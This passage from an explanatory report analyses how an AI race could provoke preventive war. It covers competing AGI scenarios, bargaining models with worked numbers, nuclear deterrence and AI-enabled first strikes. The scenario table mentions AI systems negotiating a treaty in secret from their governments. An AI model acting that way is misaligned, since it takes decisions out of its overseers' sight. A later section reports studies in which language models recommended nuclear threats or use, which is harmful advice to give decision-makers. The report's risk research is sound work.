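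In their overview of the eight scenarios, Pavel and colleagues label "Mushroom Cloud Computing" as "War" and place it in the category where a single actor leads and AGI development stops. Anthropic, by contrast, describes a close race as destabilizing and a large lead as safe. RAND's grid only organizes possibilities, so it can't show that Anthropic is wrong, but it suggests that having a clear leader can also lead to war.

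Barnett and Scher call their scenario without a winner "Threat of Sabotage". It resembles MAIM, and threats of attack keep AI progress slow. These attacks could range from hacking and corrupting models to, in extreme cases, destroying data centers or the chip supply chain.

Barnett and Scher are unsure whether such a system is likely or stable. They cite past sabotage of the German, Iranian and North Korean nuclear programs but note that sabotage has typically happened in wartime. For it to work, each country would have to detect a rival's dangerous project before the rival could finish it. Security at AI companies would have to keep out terrorists but not foreign spies. Sabotage might also stop working as each side learned to defend itself against the other's methods. Barnett and Scher suggest that countries could make the system safer by dismantling some of their data centers and chip factories,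 much as navies scrapped ships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922.

They rate the risk of war as high in this scenario and in "US National Project". They rate it as moderate in "Light-Touch", in which private companies continue with little regulation, and low in "Off Switch and Halt", in which countries agree to restrict dangerous AI and eventually stop its development. These ratings are the judgment of two people who openly favor a halt. They would need to explain how the world would enforce a halt against a nuclear power that refused to join, since that might require the same threats.

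### Why some scenarios need Taiwan and others don't

| Scenario | Taiwan | Cyber sabotage | Strikes | Military use of AI | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, competing AIs | Plays no part | Countries hack American AI projects; America retaliates | Iran hits a data center in the Gulf | AI selects targets for drones and missiles | A treaty, which the AI systems negotiate in secret |
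| *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline* | China invades in late 2026 | China steals models; nobody stops a training run | TSMC's engineers destroy their own factory | Minor | AI progress stalls for lack of chips |
| Anthropic, American lead | A source of chip technology | AI strengthens American defenses | None | American superiority deters attacks | America leads by 12 to 24 months |
| Anthropic, close race | A source of chip technology | China gains access to foreign infrastructure | None | China adopts AI quickly in its forces | China is a few months behind and gaining influence |
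| Pavel and colleagues, Cold War 2 | A possible flashpoint | Both sides have AI tools for cyberwarfare | None, but both fear a war | Autonomous aircraft, ships and submarines | Rough parity and continued rivalry |
| Barnett and Scher, Threat of Sabotage | Chip supply chains are a possible target | An early step in escalation | Possible against data centers | Fear of a decisive advantage motivates the threats | Slow AI progress, perhaps unstable |

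Takeoff speed explains the difference between the two stories at the top of the table. The AI Futures Project's story goes from ordinary AI assistants to a global treaty in twelve months. Its AI companies mostly use chips they already own, so an invasion of Taiwan in the autumn would come too late to change much. In the forum story, AI research speeds up only a little and developers need years of new chips to go further, so destroying the leading chip factory can stop all of them.

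Even a fast takeoff may depend on Taiwan's chip factories in the end. In the AI Futures Project's story, the treaty requires new chips that can run only a jointly designed AI, and the AI systems expect to need nearly a year to make enough of them. That estimate assumes a working chip industry. If a war had wrecked TSMC, making the chips could take several years. Until then, governments would have to keep most data centers closed or find another way to police them, while the economy suffered and the temptation to cheat grew.

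Anthropic's paper probably gives Taiwan so small a role because it argues for tighter export controls and related policies, and an interruption in the supply of chips from Taiwan would complicate that argument. Takeoff speed doesn't explain Taiwan's small role in either this paper or RAND's. Anthropic describes a contest that lasts for years and depends on chips, which ought to make Taiwan central. Pavel and colleagues at RAND are mostly interested in how AGI changes the world order once it exists. They also concede that they interviewed mainly AI experts, whose interests may have shaped the scenarios, and a panel of specialists on the Chinese military might have produced different ones.

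RAND's methods are more careful than a forum writer's. Two reviewers checked the report, and RAND has since run crisis exercises in which participants work through an AGI emergency with a simulated National Security Advisor. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes these exercises. RAND is therefore a better guide to which assumptions matter, but its scenarios aren't forecasts, and none of RAND, Anthropic or MIRI gives a probability of war in these documents.

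The scenarios also influenced one another. Pavel and colleagues cite Aschenbrenner, Kokotajlo and the proposal for MAIM as earlier work of the same kind, and Barnett and Scher draw on all three. The forum story borrows its technology from *AI 2027*, and the AI Futures Project was writing a variation on its own story. Several of the scenarios feature stolen models or a race between two governments partly because their authors had read the same few documents.

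## Why might a state attack because it is losing the AI race?

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, China's leaders consider a preventive war, which a state starts because it expects the balance of power to shift against it. A state starts a pre-emptive war, by contrast, because it believes it is about to be attacked. A government that is behind in AI could therefore have a motive for preventive war even if nobody in the leading country had considered attacking it.

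Writers since the ancient Greek historian Thucydides have blamed wars on one power growing faster than another, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. The modern version of this idea explains why two sensible governments might fight even though both would be better off with a deal.

### The promise a rising state can't make

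In his 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon asked why states go to war instead of agreeing on a settlement beforehand. War destroys lives and property, so there should always be some settlement that both sides prefer to fighting.

A state that is weak now but growing stronger would promise to share its future gains if that stopped its rival from attacking today. But no court or police force can hold it to the promise, and once it is strong it will do better by breaking it. The declining state knows this and may fight while it still has a reasonable chance of winning. Robert Powell developed this argument further in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). In his account, bargaining fails when power is about to shift so far and so fast that nothing the rising state can hand over now would make up for the declining state's coming losses.

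### An example with numbers

Suppose two countries dispute a benefit worth 1 a year, such as influence over a region. Each values next year's benefit at 0.9 of this year's, so the whole stream is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The winner of a war would get the entire benefit permanently. The laggard in AI has a 40% chance of winning a war now, but only a 5% chance once its rival, the leader, has superintelligence. Fighting a war reduces the laggard's payoff by c, in the same units.

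If the laggard fights now, it can expect 0.4 × 10 − c, or 4 − c.

If it waits, the most the leader can give it this year is the whole of this year's benefit, worth 1. By next year the leader has superintelligence. A war would then be worth only 0.05 × 10 − c, or 0.5 − c, to the laggard. The leader needs to offer no more than that to keep the peace, and it can offer nothing if the figure is below zero. So waiting is worth at most

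1 + 0.9 × (the larger of 0 and 0.5 − c).

When c is at least 0.5, the second part is zero, so the laggard fights if 4 − c is greater than 1, that is, if c is below 3. When c is below 0.5, the laggard also fights, because war would do it so little harm. This is a simple case of the standard result. *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (2021), which extends the same kind of model to trade barriers, finds more generally that a declining power refrains from such a war only if the war would do it enough harm.

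Suppose that war would destroy 4 of the 10 units, 2 from each side. It would then be worth 2 to the laggard and 4 to the leader. If the leader instead paid the laggard 0.3 a year forever, the laggard would have 3 and the leader 7, so both would be better off. The laggard still attacks, because the leader could stop paying in a year and the laggard could do nothing about it.

Suppose the laggard is no longer certain that the leap in power is coming, but gives it probability r. If the leap doesn't happen, the laggard is as strong next year as it is now and can insist on a settlement worth 2. Waiting is then worth 1 + 0.9 × (1 − r) × 2, or 2.8 − 1.8r, and the laggard fights only if r is above about 0.44. If war costs 1, the threshold drops to about 0.26, and if war costs 2.5, it rises to about 0.63. With a war cost of 2, a leader who saw a one-in-three chance that superintelligence would transform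 the balance of power next year would still do better to wait, though he would have good reason to be frightened.

The numbers are invented, and real governments don't calculate this way. But the example separates the things people disagree about: how damaging a war would be, how large the leap would be, how likely it is, and how long its effects would last.

### Coming second

In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that a state on track to get superintelligence second has "a strong incentive to flip the gameboard". He compares superintelligence with the first atomic bombs. A Russian government that heard America would have nuclear weapons next year could give in or gamble on destroying the American program. Similarly, if America were three months ahead of China, Beijing might consider strikes on American data centers. Alexander adds that if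 everyone sees this coming, it could also be an opportunity for a deal, perhaps a joint international AI project.

The comparison assumes that a country with a nuclear monopoly wins every dispute. The United States had that monopoly from 1945 to 1949, but the Soviet Union still tightened its control of Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. In the example, the laggard's chance of getting its way would have fallen, but not nearly as low as 5%.

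People who want their own country to win the race can't easily dismiss Alexander's argument, though. Katzke (2025) points out that the usual case for an American race to superintelligence assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. If both are true, America's rivals also have a strong reason to stop America by force. Anyone who thinks the prize is too small to provoke a war should also doubt that it justifies a dangerous race.

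### Nuclear weapons and the cost of war

Both the United States and China have nuclear weapons, so c could be enormous. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects five papers commissioned by RAND and Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania. The contributors disagree about how much protection nuclear weapons give. One of them, Fearon, doubts that AGI would produce the shift in power that his theory requires.

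Fearon's main example is North Korea. It has less than half South Korea's population and 7% of America's, and its economy is tiny. Before nuclear weapons, such a country would have been almost helpless against a determined major power unless it had a strong ally. Today its nuclear forces make it quite safe from invasion, and it has kept them despite America's far larger arsenal. Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can win the auction even if it is weaker.

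This raises c in the example, and the laggard never attacks once c is above 3. It also makes the leap smaller, because a nuclear-armed laggard can still defend what it cares about most after its rival has superintelligence. If c is 2 and the laggard's chance falls from 40% to no lower than about 31%, waiting is at least as good as fighting. Fearon concludes that a decisive AGI advantage isn't likely enough to justify an intensive arms race or an attack.

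Fearon's argument is strongest on invasion of a rival's mainland. Taiwan is a harder case, because the United States and China might both care deeply about it and neither would be defending its own mainland. He lists Taiwan among the issues over which nuclear war becomes more likely the more both sides care. He also thinks AGI could help a country seize marginal territory. His reassurance holds only if second-strike capability survives very advanced AI, and some analysts fear that it won't.

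Another contributor, Karl Mueller, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, whether or not they are right. A government that thought its rival would soon be capable of a disarming first strike could attack even if such a strike were technically impossible. By this reasoning, even if Fearon is right, his argument supports stability only if leaders in Beijing and Washington believe it.

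### A lead that nobody can see

Governments can't count AI capability the way they can count missiles. Rendall and colleagues argue that two governments may therefore disagree about who is ahead. One may also enter a crisis without knowing that the other has already broken into its computer systems. Fearon's 1995 article lists hidden information as another cause of war, since two states that both expect to win will find it harder to agree on a settlement.

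Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger is uncertainty, and that the riskiest period is before AGI arrives, when nobody knows what rivals can do. She argues that faster progress could make the world safer if it is open enough for governments to follow, and that AGI could then help leaders predict how a crisis might unfold. She expects full AGI to be 15 to 30 years away.

Miles Brundage argues that the speed of AI progress is dangerous. He predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. The strategic situation could then change within weeks or months, whereas the Cold War powers had years to develop ideas such as mutually assured destruction. A state that believed its rival was about to neutralize its nuclear deterrent might feel it had to strike first. He calls this pre-emptive war, though the usual term is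 preventive war.

The example supports Brundage on this point. Openness calms a laggard that has overestimated its rival's lead, but it alarms the laggard if the lead is real and growing, because it moves r closer to 1. In *AI 2027*, China's leaders are frightened because they know roughly how far behind they are. Faster progress also leaves the leader less time to make the concessions that keep the laggard from fighting. Openness would help more if it came with some limit on what the leader could do with its advantage.

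Uncertainty can also hold leaders back. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* (the Spanish title of a paper on how states might respond to a rival that is about to win) allows that not knowing what AGI will do might make the pressure to attack especially strong, or might discourage leaders from taking great risks against a danger they can't yet measure. In the example, the laggard attacks only if it is fairly sure of the leap, so a leader who dismisses superintelligence as science fiction won't start a war over it.

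### Catching up

A laggard that expects to catch up has less reason to fight. Suppose the leap is certain and war costs 2, but the laggard expects its rival to dominate only for a time, after which the laggard's chance returns to 40%. It then does better to wait if that period lasts five years or less. Stolen models or a natural limit to AI progress could let the laggard catch up much sooner.

The weakness of this calculation is that the leading country might use those five years to make its advantage permanent. Alexander expects whoever gets superintelligence first to have a strong incentive to use it right away, which he thinks could mean bloodless regime change in the rival country. If the trailing country's leaders feared this, they would care very little about catching up in year six.

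The leader also has a preventive motive. Suppose it has superintelligence and a 95% chance of winning a war, but expects the laggard to be level next year, when its chance will drop back to 60%. Fighting now is worth 9.5 − c, where c is its losses from war, and waiting is worth at most 1 plus 0.9 times the larger of 0 and 6 − c. The leader fights if c is less than 8.5. This is higher than the laggard's limit of 3 a year earlier because a state that is nearly certain to win has more to gain from fighting at once.

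### RAND's study of preventive attack

RAND's most direct study of the question, Burdette and Demelash's *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* (2025), reaches a similar conclusion about who is more likely to attack. It identifies variables that affect the pressure to strike, applies them to AGI and analyzes three scenarios. It finds that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

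Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark quotes the four variables in his newsletter, *Import AI 430* (2025). The first is the nature of the expected shift in power, including how large, fast and lasting it is. The second and third are how well different kinds of preventive action would work and what they would cost. The fourth is whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway.

The example covers the first variable fairly well but treats every attack as all-out war, so it misses much of the second and third. A laggard could instead try to sabotage the leader's AI project. If the laggard would lose 2 from a war, it would lose 1.8 from the leap in today's terms. Sabotage that was sure to prevent the leap would be worthwhile if the laggard expected to lose less than 1.8 by attempting it, or less than 0.9 if the sabotage had an even chance of success. A deniable attack with small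 expected losses could therefore tempt a government that would never start a war, but the victim might start one in response. RAND's study finds the greatest risk where leaders believe both that losing would put them at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction and that they can prevent this by force without setting off a general war.

Fixed, extreme beliefs about AGI make an attack more likely. Clark warns that advisers who persuade leaders that AGI will transform the world may also persuade them that it is worth fighting over. But he says most people would reject the case for keeping leaders uninformed. The risk would be lower if armies and economies needed years to make use of new AI, because a state that had fallen behind would have time to respond.

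The low overall probability deserves some weight because it comes from specialists who took the possibility of transformative AI seriously. But it is a judgment based on theory and historical comparison, and nobody has data on how governments behave when a rival is about to build AGI. A "low" risk could also be one that most people would find intolerable if the result were nuclear war.

Mueller's chapter in Kreps and colleagues groups the ways to prevent such attacks into three kinds. Hardening or hiding AI facilities makes an attack less likely to work. Threatening retaliation increases the harm an attacker can expect to suffer, although such threats are difficult to make if the victim can't prove who was responsible. Reassurance, such as sharing technology, gives the lagging state more reason to wait. Reassurance comes closest to solving Fearon's original problem, but only if the leading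 state can't take back what it has shared.

### When states attacked nuclear programs and when they held back

The nearest historical parallel is a state watching its rival build a nuclear weapon. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps studied cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. States were more likely to do either when they had already fought the rival, when the rival was highly autocratic, and when the two had very different foreign policy interests.

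All three conditions hold for the United States as a potential attacker and China as the target. The two countries fought in Korea, China is a one-party state, and they disagree about Taiwan and much else. But the study counts cases where states seriously considered attacking as well as actual attacks, so it is better at predicting when officials will consider an attack than whether a president will order one.

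Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007. In June 2025, Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The United States considered bombing North Korea's reactor in 1994, but a war would have exposed Seoul, near the border, to heavy bombardment. The United States negotiated an agreement instead. In 1969, after fighting on their border, the Soviet Union considered attacking the nuclear facilities of China, which had already tested a nuclear bomb, but held back.

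America's nuclear monopoly is the closest precedent for the case that worries RAND most. Alexander recalls that the mathematician John von Neumann wanted to attack the Soviet Union in 1947, before it could build a bomb. The United States did not attack, and its monopoly ended in 1949. This is only one case, though, and the United States had few bombs at first and had just fought a world war as the Soviet Union's ally.

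The American decision about China's nuclear program in 1963 and 1964 is closer to the case of a rival that hasn't yet succeeded. In July 1963 President Kennedy, alarmed by the program, asked Averell Harriman, his envoy at the nuclear test ban talks in Moscow, to find out whether the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would act against it or accept American action. Khrushchev wasn't interested. In 1964 Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued that a small Chinese arsenal wouldn't change the military balance enough to justify the political damage and military risks of an attack. That September, President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked American strike, and China tested its first bomb a month later.

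In the example's terms, the planner thought the leap was small and war was expensive. American officials had also feared that a nuclear-armed China would be a more aggressive enemy. That fear matches RAND's fourth variable, the belief that conflict is coming anyway. Less than eight years after the test, President Nixon visited Beijing and began to repair relations.

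## How fast could superintelligence change the military balance?

When American officials decided against attacking China's nuclear program in 1964, they knew what an atomic bomb could do and could estimate how many China might build. Nobody can make a similar estimate for superintelligence, because its military value depends on inventions that don't exist yet and on how quickly armed forces could build and learn to use them. A state has a decisive military advantage if it can defeat or coerce its strongest rival without suffering unacceptable harm. Against a nuclear power, this requires stopping the rival's retaliation, so second-strike capability matters more than any other part of the balance.

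Mitre's testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), summarized a list that he and a RAND colleague, Joel Predd, had drawn up. AGI might produce "wonder weapons" that give one country a sudden advantage, or it might shift national power more gradually. It might help amateurs make weapons of mass destruction, or act on its own against human interests. The race to build AGI might also make the world less stable, even if nobody succeeds in building it. In a later talk, Mitre stressed that progress on one of these problems can make another worse, according to a summary by the research firm NSI, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). For example, a crash program to get wonder weapons first would give rivals more reason to fear an attack.

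### Cyberattack

Mitre asked the senators what the government would do if a company announced a model equivalent to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of humans. Such a model could search software for flaws and write the code to exploit them much faster than people can. The company would already have the chips and nobody would need to build a factory, so an advantage in hacking could appear within weeks or months of a new model.

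A defender can use AI to find and fix the flaws an attacker would exploit. It can also disconnect important systems and keep backups that don't depend on computers. Repairs are slow where the software is old or the machines can't be switched off, as in power grids, so the attacker may have an advantage for a while. But a country that has lost electricity still has its missiles, so a cyberattack would be decisive only if it also kept the victim from using its nuclear weapons.

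Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, examined this possibility in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 and in an interview with 80,000 Hours. The American system for nuclear warning and command has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars, command posts and radio links. Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible way for AI to weaken such a system, and the hardest to assess. A cyberattack might delay the order to retaliate long enough for the attacker to destroy more of the defender's weapons.

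An attacker trying to disable a nuclear command network would probably have to be inside it well in advance, and a victim who found the intrusion might take it for the start of a nuclear attack. The attacker also can't rehearse on the real network, and any simulation is limited by what its builders know about a very secret system. Some command bunkers lie about 700 meters underground, where they might survive a direct nuclear hit. Even cutting off the leaders may not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister that may order a nuclear response if Britain has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to launch its missiles if its leadership was dead.

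### Submarines

Analysts call an attack that destroys a rival's whole nuclear arsenal a splendid first strike. Missile-carrying submarines are the hardest part of the arsenal to destroy because they can stay underwater for months in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks radar. Sound travels farther through water, but modern submarines are so quiet that some have collided without either crew hearing the other.

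AI might help find submarines by combining many weak signals. Sonar picks up faint sounds, magnetic detectors measure the disturbance a steel hull makes in the earth's magnetic field, and radar satellites might detect slight wakes on the surface. A program that learned to separate these signals from noise could direct underwater drones to follow each submarine. The software might be ready quickly, but the attacker would also need a huge number of sensors and drones, some of them in waters the rival patrols. Most underwater drones now have short endurance and can't communicate far without revealing their position.

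The defender can jam or sabotage the sensors, or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Russia and China can also protect their submarines by keeping them near home. Winter-Levy cites the researcher Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years. A partial counterexample is the US Navy's success in tracking Soviet submarines from the 1960s to the 1980s. Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. Even so, the US advantage never came close to making a first strike possible.

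### Mobile missiles

Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on large trucks. AI is much better suited to finding these, because the United States already has more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study. AI could learn to recognize the launchers and narrow the area where each might be hidden. In the public studies that Winter-Levy describes, the attacker then bombards that area with nuclear warheads. The satellites and warheads already exist, so better software alone could make this part of a first strike more feasible within months.

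The defenses are also cheap. Lalwani suggests hanging netting over roads and building decoy trucks, and Winter-Levy mentions making the launchers drive faster. In a crisis, the defender could also attack satellites to create gaps in coverage. The defender doesn't need equally good AI for any of this.

Destroying all of a country's launchers is difficult. Suppose a country has 100 launchers and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 100 is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If the country adds 400 decoys that the attacker can't tell from real launchers, the attacker has 500 targets. At two warheads per target, it needs 1,000 warheads, nearly two-thirds of the 1,550 that the New START treaty let the United States deploy until it expired in February 2026. The attacker would still have to deal with silos, submarines and bombers.

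The assumption of independence may make a perfect strike look harder than it is. If one new sensing method worked on every launcher, the attacker's chance of total success would be close to the chance that the method works. But nobody can test a first strike, so a leader would have to rely on advisers who had never seen the method used against an enemy trying to defeat it. Missing even one submarine could leave the enemy with as many as 200 warheads, by Winter-Levy's figure.

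### Can a large lead break deterrence?

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large lead in AI could make a disarming strike possible, and that such a strike could start and finish a war between great powers within hours. In a companion essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, he says the strike would have to destroy almost all of the rival's silos, launchers and submarines. He expects AI to help a country design and field the weapons to do it.

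Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect each improvement in finding weapons to prompt a better way of hiding them, as happened throughout the Cold War. But the defender needs time to respond. If AI produced decades of military research in a year, the defender might not know which weakness to fix, and Lalwani concedes that a takeoff that fast could change the calculation. Low-tech countermeasures are the best reply to Pimpale because a lagging country can adopt many of them before it knows what threat it faces.

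Academic work mostly supports the cautious view, but the question remains open. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* concludes that AI's effect on stability will depend fundamentally on second-strike capabilities. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, which covers new military technology more generally, finds that such technology can create reasons to strike first. It adds that adversaries may be able to use the same tools to restore the balance, though how they would do so isn't yet clear. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, sees a great deal of hype in the AI industry's claims about disarming strikes. She contrasts them with more cautious work by Edward Geist of RAND, who has argued that AI will help states deceive each other as well as find each other's weapons.

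China has more reason to worry than the United States because its arsenal is smaller and American submarines have direct access to two oceans. A technology that did not weaken American deterrence might still alarm Beijing.

### Missile defense

A country that could shoot down every incoming missile wouldn't need to find the missiles before launch. According to Lalwani, it would have to detect the launch, track perhaps hundreds of missiles moving at 20 times the speed of sound, and hit them in less than 30 minutes. AI could predict their paths, tell warheads from decoys and help design lighter interceptors.

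The interceptors, radars and satellites would still take years to build. Winter-Levy cites a possible cost to the United States of about $3.5 trillion over 20 years for a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Decoys are usually cheaper than interceptors, and an attacker can fire many missiles at once or use hypersonic weapons that maneuver in flight. A defense that stopped 95% of 300 warheads would let 15 through. An enemy could also bypass missile defenses with a nuclear torpedo or a bomb smuggled in before the war.

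Pairing a shield with a first strike would be more dangerous, because the shield would face only the few missiles that survived. An imperfect shield could look purely defensive to the country building it and threatening to everyone else. Building it would take years and be visible from space, so the rival would have time to build more missiles or attack before the shield was finished.

### Drones and robots

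AI can fly drones without a human operator for each one, which removes one limit on how many a country can use. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), a RAND study, examines how AI could affect the competition between quantity and quality, hiding and finding, centralized and decentralized command, and cyber offense and defense. It advises the American military to use AI to field forces in large numbers, deceive enemies, decentralize command and withstand hacking. In an example from the study reported in ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable*, 950 cheap drones defeat a smaller number of better ones.

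The mathematics dates from the First World War. If every drone can aim at any enemy drone, each side loses drones at a rate proportional to the number of enemy drones shooting at it. A force's strength is then proportional to the effectiveness of each drone times the square of the number of drones. A force of 300 drones would need each one to be about ten times as effective to match 950 enemy drones, since (950/300)² is roughly 10.

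Drone warfare favors whichever side can manufacture the most. China dominates the production of commercial drones, so a lead in AI might not give the United States air superiority near Taiwan. New control software could improve existing drones within months, but building millions of new ones takes factories, batteries and motors. The enemy can jam the drones, shoot them down with cheap interceptors, or bomb the factories. Much of the military danger in *AI 2027* depends on both countries building such factories within about a year.

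### Faster weapons research

*AI and International Security*, a 2026 OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, describes a scenario in which AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress at the ordinary rate. Before the last of the US Navy's twelve planned Columbia-class missile submarines entered service, undersea sensing would be fifty years ahead of where the submarine's designers might have expected it to be at the end of the ship's life.

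The paper describes one way this might happen. Superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance, make very sensitive magnetic detectors, but they work only when very cold. Generative AI is showing promise in finding materials that work at higher temperatures, although nobody has confirmed a breakthrough. Such a material could make the detectors practical at sea. Engineers would still have to manufacture them, test them in the ocean and deploy them in large numbers, and a tenfold gain in the laboratory might speed up those steps only a little. Meanwhile, submarine designers could use the same research to reduce their vessels' magnetic traces.

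Pruet and colleagues lean toward thinking that AI will speed up science, but they don't predict that research will go ten times faster, and they say there are very few measurements of AI's effect so far. They contrast Microsoft's stated goal of compressing 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25 with a warning from the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that AI might keep researchers working with flawed theories for longer. OpenAI sells the technology, which is a reason for some caution about their view.

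The paper also describes how better planning could give one side an advantage without new weapons. A military plan can look good for several steps and then fail, as when an army advances beyond its supplies. If one side's AI can reliably look eight steps ahead and the other's only five, the first side can set a trap that closes at step seven. A small improvement in planning could therefore suddenly give one side options that the other can't see. But war involves more uncertainty than chess, and errors about the enemy's position or morale would limit how far ahead any planner could usefully look.

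### How quickly armed forces adopt AI

Pruet and colleagues interviewed at least 18 people, including the former national security adviser H. R. McMaster and the RAND president Jason Matheny. Several thought the military's adoption of AI would be decisive. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, said AI's effect on the military depends mostly on how well the military assimilates it, and compared an unprepared military to a person at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. The retired general Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's AI center, blamed slow adoption on uncertainty, because decision-makers hear both that AI will end the human race and that it can't add four-digit numbers.

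Recent American experience suggests that software can spread through a military faster than hardware. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website that offered commercial AI models to a workforce of about three million. Its Replicator program, which began in August 2023, aimed to field thousands of autonomous weapons within two years, but press reports at the deadline put deliveries in the hundreds. GenAI.mil shows only how fast tools can spread, because access to a chatbot does little by itself to change how an army fights.

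War speeds up weapons production. Ukraine made a few thousand drones in 2022 and, by its government's count, well over a million in 2024. That expansion took about two years under the pressure of invasion and used simple technology that already existed. It is probably a better guide than the Pentagon's Replicator drone program to what a frightened great power could manage, but it was still slow compared with an intensification of AI research that lasts months.

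### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Officials who want to act as fast as AI allows will be tempted to let it advise them during a crisis. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have committed in some form to keeping humans in control of nuclear use, but AI's advice can still influence their decisions. Two studies in 2026 tested how language models choose when nuclear weapons are an option.

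In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had the models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 two-player games, with 329 turns in total. On each turn, both players announced an intention and secretly chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and the opponent couldn't tell that this was an accident.

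Both sides made nuclear threats or preparations in 95% of games. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when accidents escalated choices that were already extreme. Opponents backed down after a nuclear action only 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight options involving a concession, even when it was losing.

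Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games and lost every game against another model. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75%. A deadline puts the model in a position like that of a state that thinks its chance to act is about to disappear. In the scenarios about a shift in power, models always gave reasons for acting before the balance changed, but at least one scenario included an explicit warning that the player's opportunity might not return. The deadlines were also tied to particular scenarios, so Payne couldn't fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the story.

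In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) used a simpler test on a larger scale. The researchers, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. They varied the wording and the country the model advised, and put each resulting question to eight models five times, for about 380,000 answers. The models chose from a fixed list of options, and the order changed each time.

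In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Every model recommended actual use less than 2% of the time. On average, the models recommended threats or use 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Telling the models that the state's survival was at risk and mentioning the option of a strategic nuclear strike raised that rate by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 for GPT and GLM, but had no significant effect on the other five.

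The answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. An official who wanted support for a nuclear threat could sometimes get it by asking the same question again. Gemini was the most consistent model, but it also recommended nuclear use most often.

Nuclear use was common in Payne's games and very rare in the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues. Payne's models played many turns against an opponent, with a winner and a loser, while the benchmark's models gave a single recommendation. The different results suggest the setting matters at least as much as the model. Neither study compared the models with people facing the same choices, and companies have since released more capable models. The results don't predict what an AI adviser would do in a real crisis, but they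 are a good reason not to assume it would have a calming influence.

### Months or years

Within months, software could improve hacking, speed up the analysis of satellite images, deepen planning, and provide control programs for drones that a country already owns. Networks of ocean sensors, missile interceptors, large drone fleets and weapons based on new science would take years, even at the fastest industrial speed yet seen. A disarming strike would need many of these at once, so a country couldn't launch one until the slowest was ready. For an attack on the United States, the slowest is probably the ability to find its submarines. An attack on China might need less new hardware, but it would still have to overcome mobile launchers, decoys and submarines close to China's coast. The most likely early result is what Pruet and colleagues call "spiky" AI, which is exceptional at a few things,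 such as hacking, but ordinary at others.

A lagging state that feels sure its rival is about to make a decisive military leap may attack even if it is wrong. The mistake would be easy to make, because better hacking and better tracking of missile trucks could be limited gains or the first signs of a real attempt at a disarming strike.

The difficulty of testing a first strike restrains the attacker, but it doesn't reassure the defender, who can't test whether its own weapons would survive. The defender might put its missiles on higher alert, let local commanders launch them, or plan to fire as soon as its sensors report an attack. Each of these steps would protect its deterrent but make an accidental nuclear war more likely. Lalwani doubts that a president would simply accept a report that an AI had located every Chinese nuclear weapon. But China's leaders couldn't count on the president's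 skepticism, and they would have to decide how to protect their weapons before they knew whether he believed the report.

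## How likely is a blockade or invasion of Taiwan, and does the AI race change the odds?

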